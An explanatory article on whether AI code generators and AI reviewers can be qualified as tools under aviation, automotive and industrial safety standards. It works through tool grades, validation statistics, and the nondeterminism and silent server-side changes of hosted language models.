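# Can AI code generators and AI-assisted verifiers be qualified as tools for safety-critical software?

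## What does it mean to qualify a software tool?

Qualifying a software tool means gathering evidence that engineers can rely on it for a stated use in a safety-critical project. Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, as in a flight control computer, a car's brake controller, a railway signalling system or an infusion pump. Engineers build it with tools such as compilers, code generators, test runners and analysers. Standards bodies for aircraft, cars, railways and industrial plant have written rules on when a project must qualify such a tool. They wrote those rules with conventional programs in mind. Large language models now write and review code too, and whether they can be qualified under these rules depends on what the rules require of an ordinary tool.

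### Why a faulty tool matters

A tool can put an error into the product, as when a compiler turns a correct line of source code into wrong machine code. It can also miss an error that is already there. A faulty analyser that reports that the code is clean doesn't change the product, but it leads engineers to stop looking for errors.

*IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a set of slides that shares its name with the general safety standard for industrial electronics, lists lack of confidence in development tools among the causes of systematic faults. These are errors that enter through the way people specify, build and check a product, unlike the random failures of ageing hardware. Testing the finished software for long enough to rule them out is rarely practical, as the slides' arithmetic shows. If failures arrive at a constant rate with a mean time of *a* hours between them, the chance of seeing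 at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/a). To be 95% confident that the mean time is at least a million hours, the slides' example for SIL 1 (the lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels), a team would need about three million hours of running without a failure, or some 340 years on one machine. For 99% confidence it would need 4.6 million hours, and each higher SIL multiplies these figures by ten. Evidence about software therefore comes mostly from how people made and checked it, and that includes any tools that did part of the work.

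### The aviation rule

The most explicit rule is in DO-178C, the main document on airborne software. The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued it at the end of 2011, together with DO-330, a companion document on tools. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recognises both documents as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show compliance for airborne software.

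DO-178C consists largely of objectives, which are things a project must show, such as that its source code conforms to its coding standard. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, which runs from A, where a failure would be worst, to E. A project gets *credit* for a tool when the certification authority accepts the tool's result as evidence for an objective, so that people can skip or reduce a check they would otherwise have done. DO-178C defines tool qualification as the process of obtaining "certification credit for a software tool within the context of a specific airborne system".

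A project must qualify a tool when the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. Both conditions have to hold. In the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper that carries no official authority, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group works through the cases:

- A tool that plays no part in showing compliance with an objective needs no qualification.
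- A tool that could introduce an error needs none if the project verifies its output (requirements, architecture, source code or executable code) independently of the tool.
- A tool that could only miss an error needs none if the project verifies its output independently, and that verification also confirms the activity that the tool replaced.
- In every other case the project has to qualify the tool.

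The extra condition on tools that could only miss an error matters in practice. An analyser may output only a single line, such as "no errors found", and rereading that line confirms very little. Somebody has to check the search itself, which can come close to repeating it.

Qualification standards judge a tool against the work it replaces, so the tool need not be perfect. *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a white paper from the test-tool vendor LDRA, quotes DO-178C as requiring a qualified tool to give confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) reports that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automation because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis.

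How much evidence a tool needs depends on which of three criteria applies. Criterion 1 applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that it could insert an error. Criterion 3 applies to a tool that, within its intended use, could fail to detect an error. Pothon's examples are a program that turns test cases into test procedures and a checker that compares source code with the coding standard. In each case the project claims credit only for the artefact that the tool produced or examined. Criterion 2 applies when a project also uses an automated verification result to justify dropping or reducing another verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software. For example, if an analyser establishes that no division by zero can occur and the team therefore omits the robustness tests for it, the analyser moves from criterion 3 to criterion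 2.

Pothon explains why the wider claim, under criterion 2, requires more qualification work. DO-178C relies on several verification filters in a row so that one can catch errors that another missed, and this claim removes one of them.

Criterion and software level together give the tool qualification level, or TQL. The full grid appears in TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026), a guide from a compiler vendor:

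| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could miss an error, and the project drops other work because of its result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14, and most tools are TQL-5. A TQL-5 tool can be treated as a black box. The user writes Tool Operational Requirements, which state what the project needs the tool to do, and then shows that the installed tool does it. Nobody has to document how the vendor built it. For a TQL-4 tool, the requirements must also describe every function, with some detail of the architecture, and somebody must verify the tool against them.

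Users who cannot get such data from a vendor can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim only the narrower criterion 3 credit. Pothon adds that a project may later use service history to argue for dropping certain checks, if its records show that those checks never found an error the tool had missed.

Criterion 1 is much harder to satisfy. Pothon says the principal and perhaps only example is the autocode generator, a conventional program that translates a design model, usually a diagram, into source code. Qualifying one takes about as much effort as developing flight software. The vendor documents every rule for translating input to source code, reviewers check that the rules are correct, and testers verify that the program implements them. In return, the project can claim credit for most of the objectives that reviewers of source code would otherwise have to meet. Qualification supports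 the claim that "What is in the model is in the code", but engineers still have to check that the model is right.

### Cars and industrial plant

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades tools differently, starting with tool impact (TI). An engineer may choose TI1 only by arguing that a tool malfunction can neither introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car nor leave one there undetected; otherwise the tool is TI2. The engineer then rates tool error detection (TD), the confidence that something in the development process will prevent or catch the tool's wrong output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives the scale as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else. A TI1 tool always gets tool confidence level TCL1, which needs no qualification. A TI2 tool gets TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 to match its TD value.

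For tools at TCL2 or TCL3 the standard offers four methods:

- increased confidence from use, meaning a record of the same use in similar circumstances;
- evaluation of the process by which the vendor developed the tool;
- validation, which means testing the tool itself;
- development of the tool in accordance with a safety standard.

The choice depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most serious. For a TCL2 tool at ASIL A to C, the table that LDRA reproduces from the 2018 edition gives its strongest rating, "highly recommended," to confidence from use and process evaluation. At ASIL D, it gives that rating to validation and to development under a safety standard.

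Car makers can thus lower a tool's grade by improving the process around it. In aviation, an independent check on the output determines whether a project must qualify the tool. If it must, the likelihood that other steps will catch the tool's errors is not a factor in the grid, though a note in DO-330 lets an applicant argue for a lower level on that ground, in close coordination with the authority. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, a paper on the 2011 edition of the standard, show how much the automotive approach can save. They mapped a real chain of 37 tools with 136 distinct uses and listed what could go wrong in each use. Under the existing process, 11 tools came out at TCL2 or TCL3. The team then added checks, many of which took little effort, such as having someone read a log of every compiler call for wrong options. Ten of the 11 dropped to TCL1, which left one tool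 to qualify. The analysis took about two days per tool on average. Most of the paper's authors worked for Validas, which makes a program for this kind of analysis, so the savings are a vendor's figures, though the logic follows directly from the standard.

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard and the basis for many sector standards, classifies tools by their output. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, generate nothing that can contribute to the executable code. T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss a defect but cannot create one in the executable. T3 tools, such as optimising compilers, generate output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable.

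EL-Sayed criticises this scheme because the second edition, which is in force, does not scale its tool requirements to the SIL or analyse the risk from a particular tool. A requirements database is therefore classed as T1 and needs no qualification, even where its errors could affect safety indirectly. The draft third edition moves towards the automotive approach. In the version EL-Sayed outlines, a tool that generates code for the most safety-relevant use needs the lowest of four confidence levels if its user can detect errors directly from its input or output, and the highest if the user cannot detect them. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication in early 2027.

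| | DO-178C and DO-330 (aircraft) | ISO 26262 (cars) | IEC 61508, second edition (industrial plant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | TQL-1 (most demanding) to TQL-5 | TCL1 (no qualification) to TCL3 | T1 (no contribution to executable code) to T3 |
| What sets the grade | Criterion 1, 2 or 3, with the software level | Tool impact and the chance of catching tool errors | The kind of output the tool produces |
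| Role of the product's criticality | Raises the TQL | Guides the choice of method | None specific to T2 and T3 tools |
| No need to qualify | No credit claimed, or output independently verified | TCL1 | T1 |
| Main evidence | Verification of the tool against stated requirements | One or more of four methods | Justified selection; for T3, evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation |
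| Compiler whose output the project tests thoroughly | No qualification | TI2, but TCL1 if the tests give high confidence | T3 |
| Coverage analyser whose report nobody confirms | TQL-5 under criterion 3 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 | T2 |

### A compiler and a coverage analyser

A compiler can insert errors, and TASKING lists compilers under criterion 1. However, the Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that typical aerospace projects do not qualify the source code compiler, because system and software testing of the application verifies the compiler's output. Since the project claims no credit for the compiler being correct, the compiler does not need to be qualified.

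Slotosch and colleagues show how that reasoning can fail. In their example, a test program feeds inputs to product code and compares the results with reference values. If the compiler corrupts the product code, the comparison will very probably expose it. But the same compiler also builds the test program, and a defect there can compromise the test and let a product fault through. Their remedy is to repeat the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and a different coverage tool. Even then, the two compilers may share a commercial parser, and one bug in it would compromise both runs.

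The second edition of IEC 61508 classes a compiler as a T3 tool no matter how well the project tests its output, but the evidence used to justify the compiler can be modest. For example, EL-Sayed's sample entry for a SIL 2 product cites the compiler's reputation in the industry and the developers' successful use of it on many projects.

A test-coverage analyser measures how much of the code a set of tests has exercised. One demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the analyser wrongly reports 100%, engineers will not notice the untested branches, and faults in those branches can reach the product. No later step is sure to catch the error, because the report was the check for untested code. Aviation projects that rely on the report must therefore qualify the analyser, but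 only at TQL-5, whatever the software level. Developers need not qualify it if they use it only to see where to write more tests and measure coverage for the certification record another way, because they then claim no certification credit for it.

### One use, one version, one environment

A tool is qualified only for use on a specific system, even if a vendor advertises it as "qualified". Pothon says a qualification cannot be reused without further work, because it applies only to a system whose certification plan states the intention to use the tool. TASKING likewise describes DO-330 qualification as project-by-project. Vendors sell kits of test cases, expected results and template documents that reduce the labour, but the user still has to run the tests in the environment where the tool will be used.

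Under DO-330, a project may reuse an earlier qualification unchanged only if the required TQL is the same or lower and the tool's version, data, operational requirements and environment have not changed. If only the environment changes, for example through a workstation upgrade, the user analyses the impact and can often resolve any issues without the vendor. If the tool itself changes, the analysis must identify which verification to repeat. The FAA expects this impact analysis even for tools qualified under the earlier DO-178B. According to EL-Sayed's summary, clause 7.4.4 of IEC 61508 requires each new version of an offline support tool to be qualified.

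General approval of a tool carries more weight outside aviation. Certification bodies such as the German TÜV organisations approve tools against ISO 26262 or IEC 61508, and many projects rely on the certificates. LDRA's explanation is that aviation safety requirements start from a particular aircraft and its systems, whereas standards in the IEC 61508 family also govern suppliers whose components may be used in many products. Even so, Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes that impact, detection and the resulting TCL depend on how a project uses the tool. According to EL-Sayed's summary, the developers who use the tool remain responsible for qualifying it.

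### What an AI code generator consists of

An AI code generator is a large language model, alone or inside a larger program, that engineers use to write or change source code. Unlike an AI code generator, the autocode generator described in the aviation documents follows translation rules that its vendor can list.

An AI code generator is built around a model, a neural network with billions of numerical weights that its developer adjusted using large amounts of text and code. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It does not look up a rule for turning a requirement into code. What it has learned about programming is stored in the weights, and no document lists it.

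A sampling step then turns scores into a choice. In the usual scheme, a token with score *z*ᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator can change. A low T concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high T spreads it out. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the output is complete.

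The input text includes the engineer's request and standing instructions that the vendor or the engineer's company has written and the engineer may never see. It also includes retrieved context, such as source files, interface descriptions or coding rules that a search component selects from the project. The same request can yield different code when the search component selects different files.

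Many current products add an agent, a program that runs the model in a loop and gives it access to tools. When the model's output contains a command to open a file, edit it, compile the project or run the tests, the agent executes the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model may go through dozens of rounds before an engineer sees any code, and that code also depends on the compiler, the test suite and whatever else the agent had access to.

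A product name alone therefore identifies very little. To record which AI code generator produced a file, an engineer would have to note the model and its version, the sampling settings, the full instructions, the material the search component retrieved, and the agent with every tool it could run.

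## Where do AI coding tools fall in the existing classifications, and could one pass?

Existing standards grade a tool by what a project uses it for, so they already apply to AI code generators and to AI tools that review code or write tests. One language model used for several of these tasks can receive several grades on the same project. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800, its document on AI in road vehicles, gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, so car makers still use the ordinary tool clause of ISO 26262.

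One example is a small ASIL D function in a car's brake controller. It receives the brake torque requested by another part of the software and the maximum torque that current conditions allow, and it returns the lower of the two. If the signal for the maximum is invalid, it returns a fixed safe value. An error in this function could lock the wheels or leave the driver with too little braking.

AI assistants already work on functions of this kind. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes one that Amazon Web Services and the car supplier AUMOVIO built for production C and C++ code. The paper's sample function, also ASIL D, rejects engine speeds outside 800 to 6,000 rpm. The model receives the function's signature, a comment that cites its requirements, the full text of those requirements and any diagram of the expected behaviour.

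### Five uses of AI on the brake function

If a model writes the whole function, the function could return the higher torque instead of the lower, so the tool impact is TI2. Later checks affect only the error detection rating. If the code goes straight into the product, that rating is TD3, which TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, slides from a German certification body on the first edition of the standard, describes as detection by coincidence. The tool then comes out at TCL3. The project can argue for TD1 if an engineer reviews the function against its requirement, a static analyser checks it against the coding rules, and a tester who has not seen the code writes tests from the requirement, including one that requests more torque than the maximum. The reversed comparison would fail that test. TD1 gives TCL1, so the tool would not need to be qualified.

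That argument depends on checks that can catch this particular mistake. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, one misreading of the requirement can produce wrong code and a test that passes it. The assistant at AUMOVIO has a verify command that developers can run on any code, because Zinovyeva and colleagues consider a check unreliable if the agent can skip it. But its checkers only match text patterns, and they leave out every rule that requires following data through a program. They would miss a reversed comparison, which contains no forbidden pattern. Generated C code scored better on these checkers than code that AUMOVIO's engineers had shipped, but Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to what the checkers reward, not to better code. They say that production use requires established automotive analysers.

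When the model only suggests lines and an engineer edits them, the tool is still TI2, since an accepted line becomes product code. Woven by Toyota's *Agentic AI for a Zero Accident Future* describes a similar tool, MISRA Copilot, named after the MISRA guidelines for writing C and C++ in critical systems. It proposes corrections but never alters code itself, and an engineer accepts or rejects each one. An engineer who accepts a line takes the author's role, so the project needs the same review and tests as for hand-written code. With those checks, the tool can reach TCL1. If the project reduces them because an engineer has seen every suggestion, it has to justify the tool's TD rating by that engineer's attention alone.

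Tests that a model writes don't become part of the brake controller, but they can hide its faults. If the model sets the expected torque at 300 newton-metres where the requirement allows 250, the test passes faulty code. A coverage report won't reveal this, because it measures which code ran, not whether the expected result was right. The tool is TI2, and it is TCL3 if nobody compares the expected results with the requirement. It can drop to TCL1 if an engineer makes that comparison for every test, or if the team keeps its own full set of tests and runs the generated ones as extras.

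A model that reviews code can compromise safety by reporting no errors when some exist. NVIDIA has published a classification of a similar tool, one that checks written requirements. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes this tool, which reviews the software requirements of NVIDIA's DriveOS system. Although the tool cannot edit the requirements, Di Miscio and Saracino rate it TI2 because an error it misses may surface late in development and affect safety. They claim TD1 based on the tool's design, checks on its input and output, rules for its users, and later activities that would expose the error. They also tune it to raise too many alarms rather than too few. They expect the tool to reach TCL1, provided nobody uses it as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate.

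This is the company's own position, not an assessor's verdict. The slides justify automation on the grounds that comparing thousands of documents with one another by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. Yet the company argues to the assessor that human review, with the tool's help, has validated the requirements. The tool gives engineers a second opinion on pairs of documents they would have compared anyway. For other pairs, it adds a check the project lacked, but a report of no problems is not evidence that an engineer compared the documents.

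The last use is sorting the warnings of a static analyser, a program that searches code for defects without running it. Analysers raise many false alarms, and a model can label each warning as real or false. If it dismisses a genuine warning that the torque calculation can overflow, and engineers read only the warnings labelled real, the defect may go through, so this use is rated TI2 and TD3, which gives TCL3. If the model only orders the list and engineers read all of it, the project can argue for TCL1. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies engineering uses of language models by autonomy, impact and how observable the resulting artefact is. Observability is the difficulty here, because a reviewer can find a wrong line of code but doesn't see a dismissed warning. According to *Axivion for AI Powered Workflows*, the tool vendor Qt keeps AI out of its core analysis so that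 the analysis stays qualifiable, and customers choose whether to connect a model to it.

In all five cases, a TCL1 classification means the project doesn't have to qualify the tool, but it still has to do all the checking. Validas describes TCL1 as an instruction not to trust the tool, and adds that relying on TCL1 can cost more than qualifying the tool when the checking is manual. The consultancy LHP advises teams to treat the whole AI workflow as a tool and evaluate it explicitly before assuming TCL1.

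### The same uses at aviation level A

An aviation counterpart is a software level A function that limits how far a flight control computer may move the elevator. The grades matter here only if the project claims credit for the model's output without verifying it independently.

| Use of AI | Cars, ASIL D: no later step would catch the error | Cars: checks that could support TCL1 | Aviation, level A: credit claimed, output not verified |
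|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the function | TCL3 | Independent review, static analysis, tests written from the requirement | TQL-1 |
| Suggests lines | TCL3 | The same checks as for hand-written code | TQL-1 |
| Writes tests | TCL3 | An engineer compares each expected result with the requirement | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the project drops other work because of the tests |
| Reviews code | TCL3 | Engineers review the code in full as well | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if a clean report also replaces other work |
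| Sorts warnings | TCL3 | An engineer reads the dismissed warnings too | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the project drops other work because of the sorting |

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's example of a TQL-1 tool is almost exactly the case in the first row: a generator that turns diagrams into level A source code which nobody reviews against the diagrams. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) goes further and says that code generation by foundation models would need the strictest qualification category, because the code might contain bugs. That is right for unverified code but not in general, since compilers may contain bugs too and aviation projects normally leave them unqualified.

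An AI reviewer with no later check on its work gets the worst automotive grade, but in aviation it may need only TQL-5, even for level A software. TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box, so nobody has to explain how the model works internally. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Inconsistency between Tool Qualification Assurance objectives and Tool Planning process objectives* (2018), the project also needs no tool development plans or standards.

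The difficulty at TQL-5 is setting an operational requirement that a model can be shown to meet. No team could show that a model finds every departure from a software requirement. A team could measure whether it finds, say, 95% of them, but would then have to persuade the authority that this gives at least as much confidence as the human review the model replaces.

### What DO-330 requires of a code generator

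An AI code generator that writes the elevator function would have to meet the full set of TQL-1 objectives if no one verifies its output. Guidance from the European regulator EASA, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, makes the applicant responsible for producing the necessary data, whoever built the tool. Pothon describes how DO-330 divides the work between a tool's user and its developer, and that division shows where a learned model falls short.

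The user can write the Tool Operational Requirements. For the elevator function, they might specify that the tool takes a requirement in the project's template, along with the relevant interface descriptions, and produces a C function that implements that requirement and nothing else and follows the project's coding rules. The user must also confirm that the Tool Operational Requirements are complete enough for the credit claimed, install the tool in its working environment and test it there. None of these steps requires knowing how the model works internally.

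A user who holds a copy of the model can do configuration control, which means recording and preserving exactly what the team assessed. For example, Zinovyeva and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, on AUMOVIO's production code. A company with such a model can archive the weights, the program that runs them and the standing instructions. A company that reaches a model only through its vendor's service depends on the vendor to preserve these, and has to deal with any version changes the vendor makes.

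The vendor can supply development plans, a description of the network's architecture and the source code of the program that runs it. Engineers could trace that program to its own requirements, such as multiplying two matrices correctly, but no line of the program, and no identifiable group of weights, corresponds to a rule like "when a requirement sets an upper limit, generate a comparison that returns the lower value".

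That missing rule is the central gap, because DO-330 requires the Tool Requirements to describe all of the tool's functions. The vendor of an autocode generator supplies a list of translation rules, but nobody can write such a list for a trained model. The Tool Requirements must also identify failure modes and define how the tool responds to each one to avoid generating wrong output. An autocode generator can reject an invalid diagram with an error message. A model may turn a contradictory requirement into code that looks reasonable, and its vendor cannot list the inputs that will cause this.

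To verify a tool at TQL-1, testers must show that their requirements-based tests exercise its code thoroughly. This coverage is informative for a conventional generator because different translation rules sit in different parts of its code. But the program that runs a model does much the same arithmetic for every prompt, so a handful of prompts could exercise most of it and provide very little evidence about whether the model writes correct limiters.

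DO-330 also requires users at every level, including TQL-5, to analyse the tool's known problems for any effect on its operational requirements. For a conventional tool, an entry might be "version 4.2 drops a type conversion inside nested macros", and a user can then search the project for nested macros or forbid them. For an AI model, the vendor can publish error rates and typical mistakes, and a user can log failures, but neither can state the exact conditions that trigger a mistake or confirm that a new version has removed it.

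DO-330 lets a user supply data that the vendor of a commercial tool does not provide. This works where the information could exist, for example when a user writes requirements for an undocumented option of a conventional tool and tests the tool against them, but not where nobody knows the rules the tool follows. An applicant could still propose a different route, since the FAA treats DO-178C and DO-330 as one acceptable means of compliance, not the only one. That route would probably have to rely on an AI model's measured behaviour, which the automotive standard allows as evidence.

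### The four automotive methods

ISO 26262 lists four methods for qualifying a tool. For a code generator used on a brake function at TCL3 and ASIL D, the first edition rates validation and development under a safety standard above the other two. The ASIL D ratings are the same at TCL2, according to the first edition's table as reproduced by TÜV SÜD.

Daily use by millions of programmers does little to qualify a model through confidence from use, because the earlier use must resemble the new one. TÜV SÜD also lists enough data, an unchanged specification and a systematic record of known errors as conditions. A web developer's experience with a model has little bearing on brake software. Zinovyeva and colleagues say that automotive code follows layered architectures and company conventions that are rare in general-purpose models' training data. Most users also keep no systematic record of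 errors. A car supplier could collect suitable data on its own projects, but it would start small. AUMOVIO's pilot had nine developers and lasted two weeks. TÜV SÜD objects to this method for ordinary tools because they often change, and that objection is stronger for models.

Evaluation of the development process means auditing the vendor, and doing so again for each new version. A model developer could let an auditor check its records of data selection, training and testing and confirm that the staff followed their procedures. But the auditor would have no established way to draw conclusions about brake code from those procedures. When a compiler vendor reviews a design or traces a requirement, it removes a recognisable kind of error. Training a model on more text may lower its error rate, but the developer can find out by how much only by testing the finished model.

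Developing an AI tool in accordance with a safety standard would leave the same gaps as under DO-330. TÜV SÜD notes that no safety standard is fully applicable to tool development, so a vendor may select a relevant subset of requirements. For an AI product, that subset could cover the agent program, its file handling and its interface to the compiler but leave out the model, which writes the code.

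That leaves validation, which requires evidence that the tool meets its specified requirements, an analysis of the errors it makes and an examination of its response to anomalous conditions. TÜV SÜD cautions that this takes a validation suite matching the use cases. A learned model can undergo such testing, because testers need only its inputs and outputs, but they need far more tests than for a conventional generator. Pothon describes how a team can validate an autocode generator on a set of representative input files. Engineers can choose these because they know the translation rules, so a test of one rule stands for a whole class of inputs. For a language model, nobody can draw the boundaries of those classes, so testers are left with statistical sampling. A correct limiter for brake torque doesn't establish that the model will write a correct limiter for steering torque, or that it will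 get the brake version right when someone rewords the requirement.

### How many clean trials would validation take?

Count one trial as one generated function that somebody checks for correctness, and let *p* be the unknown probability that a function is faulty. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

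(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A team needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that fewer than 1 in 100 functions are faulty, and about 30,000 to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free running hours. A single failure raises the second figure to about 47,000. If the team responds by changing the prompt or the model, it has a different tool and must start counting again.

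Even this result may not satisfy an ASIL D project. If the true fault rate were 1 in 10,000, a project with 5,000 generated functions would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one faulty function.

Someone also has to check whether each trial is clean, which would take roughly 17 person-years for 30,000 trials at one hour per function. Reviewers miss some faults, and this loosens the bound. If they catch only 70% of faulty functions, the bound after n trials with no faults found is 3/(0.7n), so the team needs about 43,000 trials to support the same claim.

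The supply of realistic tasks is another constraint. Zinovyeva and colleagues drew on several active AUMOVIO projects, kept just over 6,000 functions whose documentation was complete enough to specify their behaviour, and held back 822 for evaluation. They counted coding-pattern violations rather than faults, but even if all 822 generated functions had been correct, the upper bound on the fault rate would have been about 1 in 274. With the full set, it would have been about 1 in 2,000.

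Those figures also assume that the tasks are independent, an assumption that real code weakens. AUMOVIO's data contained near-duplicate functions, and the team built a separate training set without them. Thirty near-copies of a pointer check provide little more information than one. Running the same tasks repeatedly doesn't multiply the evidence either. A team that generates 100 versions of each of 300 functions has 30,000 outputs but only 300 tasks, so its bound on the share of task types the model tends to get wrong is nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000.

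The result applies only to the exact combination of model, settings, instructions and surrounding software used in the trials. A new model may be better on average but worse at torque limits, and the old trials don't rule that out. To reuse the old figure, the team would need evidence that the two versions behave alike on these tasks, which means rerunning many of the trials.

The prompts matter in the same way, because the bound describes the average error rate over tasks drawn from the same mixture as the tested ones. If the trials used polished requirements from finished projects, they are weak evidence about the error rate on a new project's half-written requirements. The average can also hide a higher error rate on one kind of task. Suppose 1% of the 30,000 tasks were torque limiters. The team would then have 300 clean trials on functions like the one in the brake controller, and could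 claim only that fewer than about 1 in 100 such functions are faulty.

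## Do nondeterminism and silent model updates rule out qualification?

A team can rely on its validation trials only while it still runs the tool it tested. An AI code generator can answer the same request differently because of random sampling, the way a server groups requests, changes a provider makes without changing the model's name, or changes in the agent, its instructions or the files it retrieves.

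### Random sampling

Sampling can turn a correct comparison into a wrong one. Suppose that, for the comparison in the brake function, "<" has a score of 2, ">" has a score of 1, and all other tokens score far lower. At temperature 1, the software picks "<" about 73% of the time and ">" about 27%. At temperature 0.2, it picks "<" about 99.3% of the time and ">" about 0.7%.

Many services also discard the least likely tokens. According to Anthropic's engineering report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the usual cut-off keeps the tokens that together hold 99% or 99.9% of the probability. This removes nonsense, but the model can still choose a plausible wrong operator.

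Small chances of choosing a less likely token add up over a whole function. If a code generator picks the most likely token 99.5% of the time at each step, it produces the most likely version of a 150-token function in only 47% of runs. Most deviations would be harmless, such as a different variable name.

An operator can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the top-scoring token, or by fixing the seed of the random number generator. Identical scores would then give identical code, but the scores can still vary.

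### Requests that share a server

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 on an ordinary machine, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, explains why the order of the additions changes between runs.

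Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that nondeterminism arises because graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. The operations that turn a prompt into scores don't depend on which calculation finishes first. When the lab's engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit.

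Batching causes the nondeterminism. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software divides each long sum among processor cores in a way that depends on the batch size. Dividing a sum differently changes the order of additions, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one is chosen, and the texts then diverge because each chosen token becomes input for the next. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on how busy the server is.

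To measure the effect, the engineers sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct. Because the prompt asked for prose, the experiment didn't measure how often generated code would differ, or how often the difference would change what the code does.

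The engineers then rewrote the affected operations so that they add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slows the server down. On one GPU with a smaller model, a test load took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one, which the engineers had not yet tried hard to speed up. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models, that builds on this work, so an operator need not write one from scratch. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or a different version of the numerical library may still produce different values.

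### Changes behind an unchanged name

Engineers request a hosted model by name, but the provider chooses the chips, compiler and server settings that run it, and can change them without changing the name. The provider can also point a general name at newer weights.

Anthropic's report describes three faults of the first sort, which degraded answers between August and early September 2025. In one, servers began on 5 August to send about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average.

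A configuration error on 25 August made some servers assign high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. A compiler would reject most such code, so this is the least worrying of the faults for a safety-critical project.

The remaining fault surfaced after Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024, when they found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They removed it in late August 2025 because they had rewritten the sampling code and believed this fixed the root cause. The workaround had masked a deeper bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before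 it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users, but caught none of this. The company attributes this partly to noisy evaluations and partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. It also states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. User complaints prompted the investigation. According to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic told customers only on 12 September that the sampling fault also affected an older model, Opus 3, more than two weeks after the deployment. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about these services, notes that Anthropic had already reported separate faults that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

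The model names had not changed and, according to Anthropic, neither had the models. A project that recorded "Sonnet 4" for a function generated on 31 August would have had an accurate record, but it would have used a different tool from the one it tested in July. The repair also changed the tool slightly, and Anthropic warned that some users might need to readjust their sampling settings.

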